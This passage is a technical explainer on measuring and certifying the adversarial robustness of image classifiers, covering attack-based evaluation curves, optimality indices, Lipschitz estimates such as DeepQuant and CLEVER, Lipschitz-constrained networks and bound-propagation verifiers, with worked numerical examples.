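These higher figures all come from AutoAttack, which can also miss changes that alter a decision. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest AutoAttack figure on RobustBench scored 75.28 percent, but a later attack lowered this to 73.10 percent by replacing the gradient of one unusual component with that of a smoother approximation. That puts the network second instead of first. Another entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent when someone attacked it with pictures made to mislead a related network, and a third fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent, mostly because the attackers ran Square from 30 fresh starts. RobustBench therefore treats AutoAttack and attacks tailored to a particular defence as complementary, and ranks networks by the lowest figure known.

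### From one radius to a curve

A leaderboard entry gives a network's robust accuracy at one radius. The *robustness-perturbation curve* shows robust accuracy at every radius, and running a minimum-norm attack once per picture is enough to plot the whole curve. Its height at radius *ε* is the share of pictures for which the smallest change the attack found was larger than *ε*.

Here are made-up L-infinity distances for five test pictures. The network gets the first one wrong without any attack, so its distance is 0.

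| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change found by any attack | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Smallest change found by attack A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With the best result for each picture, the curve starts at 80 percent, has fallen to 40 percent by 8/255 (about 0.031) and reaches zero at 0.08. Attack A alone gives 60 percent at 8/255, because it doesn't find the smaller change to picture 3. The area under each curve equals the average distance, which is 0.032 for the best results and 0.038 for attack A.

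Cinà and colleagues' score compares these areas. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call it the *Attack Optimality Index* (AOI):

AOI = (*B* − area for the attack) / (*B* − area for the best results)

*B* is the accuracy on unaltered pictures multiplied by the radius at which the best curve reaches zero, here 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. It is the area that would remain if the attack altered no decisions within that radius. Attack A therefore scores (0.064 − 0.038) / (0.064 − 0.032), or about 0.81. An attack's overall score is the average of its scores on several networks.

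No attack in Cinà and colleagues' tests scored 100 percent. The best on CIFAR-10 scored 98.4 percent in L0 and 97.6 percent in L-infinity but only about 93 percent in L1 and L2, so even the best attacks missed closer adversarial examples that others found. The index compares each attack only with the others in the pool, so it can't detect an adversarial example that they all miss.

### Combining attacks under a query budget

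In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues turned this into a method for evaluating defences. They call the curve made from the best result for each picture the *attack frontier*. Running every attack in full on every new network would take too long, so they looked for a faster combination that comes close to the frontier. They chose from seven attacks, which could also start from random points or aim at particular wrong classes. Starting with no attacks, their procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever run raises the average AOI most per extra query, until it has used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. Some attacks end up with very few queries. In L1, for example, FMN's main run gets only 100, because more would rarely improve on the other runs' results.

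They chose the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 pictures for each network and norm. This is how the 12,000-query combinations compared with AutoAttack on those 13:

| Norm | Networks where the combination did at least as well over the whole curve | Networks where it did at least as well at the standard radius | Average robust accuracy at the standard radius, compared with AutoAttack |
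|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The first column of results somewhat favours the new method, because Scionis and colleagues built the combinations to do well on the AOI and drew the frontier from their own pool of attacks. AutoAttack produces no curve, so they reconstructed one by running it at ten radii and joining the points with straight lines. The comparison at the standard radius favours AutoAttack, which is designed to work at a single radius.

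Even so, the L2 result is substantial. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3 percent of pictures correctly classified at an L2 radius of 3.0, and the new combination left 15.5 percent. Nearly a quarter of the pictures that had survived AutoAttack could therefore be misclassified after a change within that radius. Attacks of this type seem to offer little further gain in L-infinity, which most defences and attacks are designed for.

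AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries per picture on the 13 networks, depending on how quickly its attacks succeeded. The largest combination therefore uses more queries than a single AutoAttack run, but that run covers only one radius. In L2, the 4,000-query combination was already at least as good as AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of the 13 networks.

### Rankings that depend on the radius

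Two networks' curves can cross, so the network that is safer at one radius may be less safe at another. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten different L2 radii, 17 of the defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet in L-infinity, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

Some of this reordering was inevitable. Near radius zero, the ranking is close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy. At very large radii, the defences fail on almost every picture, so tiny differences can change the order. In L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of defences that changed order beyond the standard radius, so most of the reordering on ImageNet presumably happens at smaller radii. The standard leaderboard order is therefore probably a fair guide to larger changes in L-infinity, but it is a worse guide in L2.

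Their alternative, the *Defense Optimality Index* (DOI), needs no reference radius. For each picture, they take the largest distance that any defence achieves, and these distances together form the *defense frontier*. A network's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. Since the areas are average distances, a DOI of 0.5 means that the average change an attacker needs is half what it would be against the best defence for each picture.

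Ranking networks by DOI can give a different order from the leaderboard's. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest L-infinity DOI, 87.7 percent, ranked third in robust accuracy at 8/255, about one point behind two others. Its developers had trained it against L-infinity attacks, and its DOI was much lower in the other norms, at 54.2 percent in L2 and 25.5 percent in L1. Robustness in one norm is a poor guide to robustness in another, so anyone using these figures to assess safety has to decide which kinds of change matter.

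The DOI avoids choosing a radius by weighting all radii equally, up to the one at which the last picture fails. This is a drawback for measuring disagreement with people, because resistance to a change so large that people would relabel the picture counts as much as resistance to one they could not see. Scionis and colleagues advise checking where on the curve robustness matters for the intended use. The index also depends on which defences are in the pool, so adding a strong one lowers the scores of the others.

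Extra queries can only lower the curves, so a comparison can sometimes stop early. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the current network's curve after 12,000, the other 8,000 are unnecessary. This shows only how the two networks would compare under the full combination. A stronger attack could still find closer examples for the current network, so its true curve might be lower than the measured one.

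That is a particular concern when a defence masks gradients. Every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool uses gradients, and they acknowledge that the pool does not evaluate such defences accurately. AutoAttack does include Square, which does not use gradients.

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the altered picture through the network, confirming the wrong label and measuring the distance from the original, and later work cannot overturn the result. Showing that no closer example exists requires a proof covering every picture within the radius. For one CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, AutoAttack leaves 32.64 percent of pictures correctly classified at a radius of 8/255, and 32.24 percent are proved to withstand any change within that radius. The attacks can therefore have missed failures on at most 0.4 percent of the pictures. But the network's developers trained it to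 make such proofs possible, and it recognises only 44.73 percent of unaltered pictures. The leaderboard gives no proved figure for its top-ranked network, whose true robust accuracy could be anything up to 73.71 percent.

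## Estimating a safe radius from how fast the output changes

An attack can only lower the upper limit on a safe radius. A lower limit requires a reason why no nearby picture can fool the network, for example that the network's output changes too slowly. If a class's score leads its rivals by 0.6 and the lead can shrink by at most 12 per unit of distance, the picture has to change by a distance of at least 0.05 before the lead is gone.

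Mathematicians call this speed limit a *Lipschitz constant*, after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A function *g* has the Lipschitz constant *K* in a region if, for any two points *x* and *x′* in it:

|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)| ≤ *K* × ‖*x* − *x′*‖ₚ

Any number larger than *K* also satisfies this, so the useful constant is the smallest one. For a smooth function on a norm ball, it equals the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in the ball. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so dividing the margin by a single number gave the exact distance in the two-pixel example (0.8 / 5 = 0.16 in L2). A deep network's gradient varies from picture to picture, and nobody can check every picture in the ball to find the largest norm.

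A local constant, which holds only in one ball, is usually much smaller than a global one, so it gives a larger radius. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) used this idea to give the first guaranteed lower bounds on the safe radius for individual pictures, but its formula for neural networks covered only those with one hidden layer.

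### One property for several kinds of risk

Xu and colleagues also apply the argument to risks other than misclassification. They define a *safety property* *s*(*x*), a number that is calculated from the network's output probabilities and should be negative whenever the risk is present. Only the formula for *s* changes from one risk to another.

| Risk | *s*(*x*) | When it is negative |
|---|---|---|
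| Misclassification | *f*ₐ(*x*) − *f*_b(*x*) − *ε* | class *a* leads class *b* by less than *ε* |
| Uncertainty | *D*(*x*) − *ε* | the probabilities are nearly equal across all classes |
| Reachability | *f*ⱼ(*x*) − *ε* | the probability of class *j* is below *ε* |

In the first row, *a* and *b* are normally the two most probable classes on the original picture. Class *b* can also be a particular wrong label that an attacker wants. In the second row, *D* measures how far the probabilities are from uniform.

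For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.80 for cat and 0.18 for dog, an *ε* of 0.1 gives *s* = 0.52. If cat's lead over dog falls below 0.1, *s* becomes negative, even if "cat" is still the top label. A positive *ε* therefore makes the test stricter, so it also flags pictures on which the network is merely unsure. Xu and colleagues suggest a positive *ε* for finding confident misclassifications, but that would require a negative one.

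The reachability formula has the wrong sign for the risk the paper describes, which is a probability that rises too high. If software raises an alert when the probability of "firearm" reaches 35 percent, the property should be 0.35 − *f*ⱼ(*x*). This gives 0.25 for a picture at 10 percent and −0.05 for one at 40 percent.

### From the steepest change to a radius

The next ingredient is a steepness, which Xu and colleagues call a *Lipschitzian metric*:

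*Q* = the largest value of |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x′*)| / ‖*x* − *x′*‖ₚ over all pictures *x′* in the ball of radius *d* around *x*

*Q* uses only comparisons with the original picture *x*, whereas a Lipschitz constant uses all pairs of pictures in the ball. So *Q* is never larger than the smallest local Lipschitz constant, and it can be much smaller if the output changes rapidly only far from *x*.

Their theorem states that if *s*(*x*) is not negative and *s*(*x*)/*Q* is at most *d*, the ball of radius *s*(*x*)/*Q* is safe. The proof is short:

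1. Take any picture *x′* within a distance of *s*(*x*)/*Q* from *x*. It lies inside the ball of radius *d*, so the definition of *Q* covers it.
2. Between *x* and *x′*, the value of *s* changes by at most *Q* times the distance.
3. That is at most *Q* × *s*(*x*)/*Q* = *s*(*x*), so *s* cannot fall below zero.

With *s* = 0.6, *Q* = 12 and *d* = 0.1, the safe radius is at least 0.05. If *Q* were 4, the formula would give 0.15, but *Q* covers only pictures up to a distance of 0.1, so the proof would only guarantee a safe radius of at least 0.1.

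The result can be too cautious even when *Q* is exact. Suppose a two-class network is almost certain everywhere, so *s* stays near 1 up to the decision boundary at distance *R*, then drops to about −1. The steepest change is then 2/*R*, and the formula gives *R*/2, half the true safe radius. The drop below zero doesn't affect where the label switches, but it still increases *Q*.

### How DeepQuant looks for the steepest change

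The theorem leaves the hard part, which is finding *Q*. DeepQuant, the program that Xu and colleagues wrote for this, looks for the picture with the smallest ratio of distance to change in *s*. It uses *mesh adaptive direct search*, an optimisation method that needs only the function's values and no gradients, so the program can treat the network as a black box. Each round has up to three stages:

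- **Search.** The program tests a set of pictures on a mesh, a grid of points around those it has already tried.
- **Poll.** If none of them improves on the best picture so far, it tests pictures a fixed step away from that one, in a range of directions.
- **Update.** A better picture becomes the new centre, and the mesh stays as it is or becomes coarser. If both stages fail, the program halves the step and makes the mesh finer.

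It stops when the step is smaller than a millionth or when it has used up its queries. For L1 and L2 balls, it also adds a penalty that keeps the search inside the ball.

The pictures within a stage do not depend on each other, so DeepQuant runs them through the network as a batch on a graphics processor. This made evaluating 1,000 pictures 25 times faster on a low-end card with a 16-layer MNIST network. A full poll still needs at least one more picture than there are pixel values, or 785 for an MNIST digit and 150,529 for an ImageNet photograph at the usual size.

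### Speed and accuracy on small networks

Xu and colleagues compared DeepQuant with three verification tools. Reluplex, which proves statements about a network by treating it as a system of constraints, and SHERLOCK, which alternates local search with integer programming, both require networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero). DeepGO works with other units too, such as tanh. Each tool had to find the range of a network's output over a box of inputs to within 0.01. These are five of the ten networks:

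| Network | Inputs | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO | DeepQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 1 layer of 100 units | 2 | 1.9 s | 115 s | 0.4 s | 1.8 s |
| ReLU, 1 layer of 1,000 units | 2 | 478 s | timed out | 1.8 s | 1.2 s |
| ReLU, 6 layers of 250 units | 2 | 588 s | timed out | 15.1 s | 2.8 s |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 250 units | 2 | not applicable | not applicable | 14.8 s | 2.9 s |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 250 units | 5 | not applicable | not applicable | 2,680 s | 130 s |

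DeepQuant has the advantage that its running time barely depends on the size of the network, but it does depend on the number of inputs. Going from two inputs to five made DeepQuant 44 times slower and DeepGO 181 times slower, and a picture has far more than five. Reluplex's running time goes toward producing a proof, whereas DeepQuant returns the best value it has found and cannot establish by itself whether that value is within 0.01 of the truth.

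The next test used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Xu and colleagues treated DeepGO's answer as correct. DeepQuant almost matched it using about 2,000 queries, where DeepGO used 13,000, and random sampling did worse than DeepQuant even with half a million samples. This is good evidence that the search works well with five inputs.

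On an MNIST network, DeepGO was too slow to compute a true value. DeepQuant beat a million random samples on each of ten digits, but random sampling is easy to beat because random changes rarely find the directions in which a network is weak. The balls were also very large. An L2 radius of 8 lets an attacker turn 64 pixels from blank to full ink, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only 20 pixels to make people read a 3 as a 5.

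### Choosing between networks

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers use such measurements to choose a design. They trained six MNIST networks, from shallow to deep, and reported an L-infinity "robustness value" for each:

| Network | Lowest value on a picture | Highest value on a picture | Mean | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN-1 | 30.44 | 93.73 | 60.63 | 97.75% |
| DNN-2 | 19.79 | 57.30 | 32.16 | 97.95% |
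| DNN-3 | 69.40 | 100.30 | 83.97 | 98.38% |
| DNN-4 | 42.07 | 69.90 | 53.73 | 99.06% |
| DNN-5 | 41.21 | 82.78 | 59.52 | 99.16% |
| DNN-6 | 64.63 | 96.91 | 77.48 | 99.41% |

Lower values are better, despite the name, because they measure steepness. DNN-2 has the lowest mean, and Xu and colleagues recommend it for safety-critical uses. They recommend DNN-6 where accuracy matters most.

If the values are *Q* on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, the radii are small. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so a *Q* of 32.16 gives a radius of at most 0.031, and a *Q* of 83.97 gives at most 0.012. The experiment used 100 random pictures, but the means in the table cover only the five listed individually. DNN-2 has the lowest value on all five, which is encouraging but weak evidence for choosing a safety-critical design.

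DeepQuant also ran on five ImageNet networks with between 8 and 101 layers. In this test, ResNet-50 was the most robust and AlexNet, the oldest and shallowest, was the least. The test used only one photograph, and the search could change only a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5 percent of a typical image. It shows that the program runs on large networks, but the ranking could easily be different for another patch.

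### Why the computed radius is not a guarantee

Xu and colleagues present DeepQuant as able to verify robustness as well as disprove it. The theorem would justify this if the program computed *Q* exactly. But *Q* is the steepest change that exists, and the program reports the steepest change its search has found, which can be too low but never too high. The radius has *Q* in its denominator, so underestimating *Q* gives a radius that is too large.

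With *s* = 0.6 and a true *Q* of 12, as before, the guaranteed radius is 0.05. If the search stops at a picture where the steepness is only 8, the program gives a radius of 0.075. The network may be wrong on some pictures at distances between 0.05 and 0.075, and the program's output would not show this. Mesh adaptive direct search is proven to converge, but only to a point that no small step can improve, and there may be a much steeper point elsewhere in the ball.

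The reported radius is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the safe radius. An attack, by contrast, produces an image that anyone can check.

Following only two classes causes a separate problem, which would remain even if *Q* were exact. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a small change turns them into 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The first class still leads the second by 0.1, so *s* is positive when *ε* is 0, but the network now chooses the third class.

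One fix is to calculate a radius for every rival class and keep the smallest. A similar fix is to define *s* as the lead over the strongest rival at each picture. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, uses this margin for its radius. With 1,000 classes, the first fix takes 999 calculations per picture. The second takes only one, but *s* then has a kink wherever the strongest rival changes. DeepQuant uses no gradients, so the kink should not affect it much.

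### When the network cannot decide

For uncertainty examples, Xu and colleagues measure how far the network's probabilities are from uniform with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. With *m* classes:

*D*(*x*) = −(1/*m*) × the sum over all classes of log(*m* × *f*ⱼ(*x*))

*D* is 0 when all classes are equally likely, and with natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. Four cases with ten classes show how far this departs from the labelling function, which counts any tie at the top as unsure:

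| Probabilities | Gap between the top two | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every class | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 for one class, 0.011 for each of the others | 0.89 | 1.76 nats |
| 0.49 for two classes, 0.0025 for each of the others | 0 | 2.63 nats |
| 0.98 for one class, 0.0022 for each of the others | 0.98 | 3.20 nats |

A tie between two digits counts as more certain than a 90 percent answer, because the formula gives every class the same weight and the eight tiny probabilities outweigh the two tied ones. Any threshold that flags the tie as uncertain will also flag the 90 percent answer.

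Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, with each class weighted by its own probability, puts these two in the right order (1.48 nats for the tie and 1.76 for the 90 percent answer), but the tie is still far from 0. The gap between the top two classes is a simpler measure and gives the tie a value of 0.

Near-ties between two classes can occur in practice. In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) changed six pixels in a picture of a word, and a network that reads scanned text then gave one letter a 49.10 percent probability of being an R and a 49.12 percent probability of being a B.

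DeepQuant found pictures on which an MNIST network was uncertain among all ten digits. In one search within an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the divergence fell to 0. Xu and colleagues judged for themselves that people would still read such digits easily, which is plausible at 0.1 but not at every radius they used. They also measured the six MNIST networks at radii up to 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, leaving a blank square that people could not read either, so uncertainty would be the correct response.

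At a radius of 0.15, DNN-1 and DNN-2 did worse than the other four networks on uncertainty. DNN-2 is the network recommended for safety-critical use because of its low steepness, but it might be a bad choice for a car that hands control back to the driver when the classifier's uncertainty is high.

### Bounding the output between tested pictures

Unlike a plain search, a Lipschitz constant can also limit the values *s* takes between the pictures tested. Suppose two pictures differ by 0.1 in one pixel and *s* is 0.6 at both. If *s* changes by at most 12 per unit of distance, it cannot fall below 0.6 − 12 × 0.05 = 0 anywhere on the line between them. Testing the midpoint and repeating the argument on each half gives a tighter limit.

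*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) introduced DeepGO, which works this way. It tests each new point where the lower limit is lowest, and stops when the lowest value found is close enough to the lowest value possible. To handle several pixels, it nests one such search inside another. The error is guaranteed to stay within a set bound only if the Lipschitz constant used is large enough, and the running time grows very quickly with the number of pixels.

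Zhang and colleagues removed the need to know the constant in advance. Their program, DeepAgn, estimates it by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points tested so far and multiplying it by a factor above 1. It needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. They argue that the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, but the program may stop before that happens, leaving the estimate too low.

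In their own experiment, DeepAgn reported a false safe radius when the constant was fixed at 0.1 and found the correct one when it was 1 or more, though larger constants took more steps. The running time also grew exponentially with the number of pixels that could change, so the method works for a handful of pixels but is no use for a whole photograph.

### Extrapolating to the steepest point

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, accepted that sampling would miss the steepest point and tried to predict how steep it is. Their score, CLEVER, uses the network's scores before the softmax and takes these steps for each rival class:

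1. Draw 1,024 random pictures from a ball around the original. At each one, compute the gradient of the predicted class's lead over the rival, and keep the largest dual norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This is one of three types of distribution that the maxima of large samples can follow, and the only one of the three that always has a finite upper end.
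4. Treat that upper end as the local Lipschitz constant, and divide the lead on the original picture by it. If the result is larger than the ball's radius, use the ball's radius instead.

The score is the smallest result over all rival classes, so it accounts for every class the prediction could change to. Evaluating half a million gradients is slow but possible even for ImageNet networks, which the exact methods of the time could not handle.

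If CLEVER were a true lower bound, it would never exceed the distance to an adversarial example. Weng and colleagues checked this with Carlini and Wagner's attack, aimed at particular wrong classes. For the ImageNet networks MobileNet and ResNet-50, the L2 score was too high on at most 4 percent of pictures. For Inception-v3, it was too high on 15 to 25 percent, depending on the target class. They note that the excess was usually small, but in each case an adversarial example lay inside the supposedly safe ball.

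In L-infinity the score was never too high, but it was far below the attack's distances. For these networks the score averaged 0.001 to 0.003, while the attack's distances averaged 0.006 to 0.031. The true safe radius could be anywhere in between.

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel value to one of 255 steps before passing the image to an ordinary network. The rounding barely changes the images, and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is a staircase, which is flat almost everywhere, so every gradient CLEVER samples is zero and the network appears extremely robust.

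CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase function with a very narrow ramp. The function now has a Lipschitz constant, but the ramps can be so narrow that random samples almost never land on one. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have a similar effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

In reply, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that using the scores before the softmax avoids one common source of vanishing gradients. They add that CLEVER is meant for a network's designers, who know whether it contains a staircase function. They can run the picture through the staircase but calculate the gradient as if it were not there, since its output is nearly the same as its input.

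They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two such steps in front of it, one that cut each colour value to 3 bits and one that compressed the picture as a JPEG. With the second most probable class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with 3-bit colours and 0.115 with compression, so masking the gradients no longer made the network look safer.

This deals with the staircase but not with the wider objection. Goodfellow had already granted that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if the user knows what is hiding the gradients and can work around it. The problem remains when nobody has noticed the cause. A good fit to the sampled maxima doesn't help, because the samples may have missed a steep region.

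Weng and colleagues also proposed a second version of the score, which uses the gradient at the original picture and allows for how quickly it can change nearby. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this version gave an average L2 radius of 0.026 for the easiest target class, compared with 0.024 for the first version, while the attack's average distance was 0.101. The second version is also an estimate, because it relies on sampling to find the largest curvature.

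### Networks with a known limit

Instead of estimating the constant of a finished network, a developer can build the network so that its constant is known. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, give the resulting certified radius for the L2 norm:

certified radius = margin / (√2 × *L*)

Here *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores before the softmax. The √2 is there because one score can fall while another rises. With a margin of 1.5 and *L* = 1, the certified radius is 1.06. The calculation requires one pass through the network and no search.

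A network applies its layers in sequence, so its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. This product is easy to compute but often far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and divides its second by 10, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In a network with dozens of layers, errors like this multiply and make the certified radius too small to be useful.

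Designers avoid this by using *orthogonal* layers, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it in any direction. Each has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is 1 too. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep layers orthogonal, or at least to keep their constants at or below 1, during training:

- Add a penalty for departing from orthogonality. This is simple but only gets close, so the limit is not strict.
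- Train a set of unrestricted numbers and convert them to valid weights with a fixed formula.
- Start with orthogonal weights, and choose each training step so that they stay orthogonal.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough, because a network with tiny margins will still have tiny certified radii. Training must also reward large margins.

This approach does not suit every network design. Attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over unlimited inputs, because the weights they apply to an input depend on that input. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extended the approach to networks that label every pixel, but left out attention for the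 same reason.

For years these networks were also small and inaccurate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained much larger ones by keeping the weights orthogonal at each step and replacing convolutions with shifts of the picture's features. The table compares them on CIFAR-10 with BRONet, a strong 2025 design. The last two columns give the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least the size shown.

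| Network | Parameters | Extra generated training pictures | Unaltered pictures | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Most of LipNeXt's improvement is on unaltered pictures. With the extra training pictures, it is 5.5 points ahead on unaltered pictures but only 1.3 points ahead at the largest radius. On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters labelled 57.0 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. It had a certified radius of 36/255 on 41.2 percent, barely above the 40.7 percent of a BRONet with 86 million parameters and extra training pictures. The gain was larger at a radius of 1, where Hu and colleagues trained a separate network and raised the certified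 share from 14.2 to 22.4 percent, though that network labelled only 41.0 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

These radii are very small compared with the ones attacks use. An L2 radius of 36/255 allows a single value to change by 36 steps, but if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change equally, each can move by about two-thirds of a step. The usual L-infinity radius allows every value to move by eight steps. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the best network on RobustBench keeps 84.97 percent accuracy under attack, while LipNeXt has certificates for 55.8 percent of pictures at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). Some of that gap probably exists because building a network to permit a proof makes it perform worse, and some may be failures that attacks have not found.

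A known constant *L* can be used to rule out uncertainty as well as misclassification. If the margin is 1.5, *L* is 1, and a developer counts any margin under 0.5 as unsure, the certified radius is (1.5 − 0.5)/√2, or about 0.71, for uncertainty and 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, for a change of label.

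## Proving that no input within a radius changes the decision

An attack can prove that a decision is unsafe. To prove that a decision is safe, researchers can use the network's Lipschitz constant if the developer has kept it small. For other networks, they use a *verifier*, a program that takes a network, a picture and a radius and tries to determine whether the network gives every picture in the norm ball the same label. It returns "proved", "refuted" (with a counterexample) or "unknown".

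A verifier is *sound* if it returns "proved" only when every input in the ball gets the same label. It is *complete* if it always returns "proved" or "refuted", given enough time. Soundness matters more for safety because a false proof looks just like a real one, whereas a verifier that always returned "unknown" would be useless but harmless.

Researchers can turn these answers into a certified radius by bisection. If a ball is safe, every smaller ball around the same picture is safe too, so a single cut-off separates the safe radii from the unsafe ones. If the cut-off lies between 0 and 0.2, they test 0.1 first. If the verifier proves that radius safe, they test 0.15 next, and otherwise 0.05. Each test halves the range, so ten tests locate the cut-off to within 0.0002.

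The certified radius is the largest radius the verifier has proved safe. Given enough time, a complete verifier can bring it as close to the safe radius as the user likes. An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" at some radii that are safe, so its certified radius may be far below the safe radius but never exceeds it. Each test can take minutes, so benchmarks usually test one radius per picture.

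### Early verifiers

In 2016 Huang and colleagues searched the region around a picture step by step. The user picks a set of *manipulations*, each of which changes some pixel values. The program applies them one after another, checking the label each time, until the picture leaves the region. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the number of steps is finite. The search finds any misclassification in the region, provided the steps are so small that whenever both ends of a step have the same label, everything between them does too.

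Huang and colleagues concede that searching a region in such small steps is impractical. To handle larger networks, their program carries the region and the manipulations forward from layer to layer. This again relies on the awkward assumption that people could say which activations belong to the same class.

*Reluplex* (2017) used algebra instead of a grid of steps. Each ReLU unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so a network of such units is a set of linear equations with one either-or condition per unit. To check a decision, the solver searches the region for a picture whose margin is zero or less. If no such picture exists, the decision is safe.

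*Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to convolutional networks, describes the search as an extension of the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. The solver temporarily lets a unit's input and output contradict each other and repairs the contradictions as it goes. Where repairs are not enough, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The aircraft network ACAS Xu has 300 units, so the worst case is 2^300 cases, but in practice many units never need a split.

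### Interval bounds

Today's leading verifiers avoid most of these cases by first calculating how low the margin could possibly go. A network with two pixel values, *a* and *b*, and two ReLU units is small enough to do this by hand:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*a* − *b*)

margin = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

For the picture (0.6, 0.4), the units output 1.0 and 0.2, so the margin is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. How far can the picture's two values move, in L-infinity distance, before the margin reaches zero?

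*Interval bound propagation* tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. At a radius of 0.10:

1. *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. *a* + *b* therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and *a* − *b* between 0 and 0.4. Neither can be negative, so the ReLU units pass them on unchanged.
3. The margin is at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.

Interval bounds therefore certify a radius of 0.10, where the lower bound on the margin is zero, a tie. At 0.12 the same steps give a lower bound of −0.12, so the verifier returns "unknown".

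This is too pessimistic. *h*₁ can be 0.8 only when *a* is 0.5, and *h*₂ can be 0.4 only when *a* is 0.7, so no picture produces both values. The error arises because each unit's interval is calculated separately, even though both units read the same pixels. In a deep network this error can grow with every layer. However, interval bounds take very little computation, so developers can use them during training to produce networks that are easier to verify.

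### Linear bounds

*Linear bound propagation* bounds each unit with a formula in the pixel values instead of two numbers, so it tracks which pixels the units share. Stable units are easy to handle because their output equals their input if the input cannot be negative anywhere in the ball, and is zero if the input cannot be positive.

If the input *z* can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the unit is *unstable* and its graph has a bend in it. The verifier encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

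*αz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

Here *α* can be any number from 0 to 1. To find a lower bound for the margin, the verifier uses the upper line for units that reduce the margin and the lower line for units that increase it. It repeats this backwards through the layers until the bound is a linear function of the pixel values, whose minimum over a norm ball is easy to calculate exactly.

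In the example, take a radius of 0.15. Then *a* + *b* lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so *h*₁ is simply *a* + *b*. But *a* − *b* lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so *h*₂ is unstable. It reduces the margin, so the verifier uses the upper line:

*h*₂ ≤ (5/6)(*a* − *b* + 0.1)

margin ≥ (*a* + *b*) − (5/3)(*a* − *b* + 0.1) = −(2/3)*a* + (8/3)*b* − 1/6

This is lowest when *a* is as high as possible and *b* is as low as possible, at (0.75, 0.25), where it equals −1/2 + 2/3 − 1/6 = 0. Linear bounds therefore certify a radius of 0.15. No method could certify a larger radius, because the units actually output 1.0 and 0.5 on the picture (0.75, 0.25), which makes the margin zero.

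| Radius | Lowest margin by interval bounds | Lowest margin by linear bounds | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
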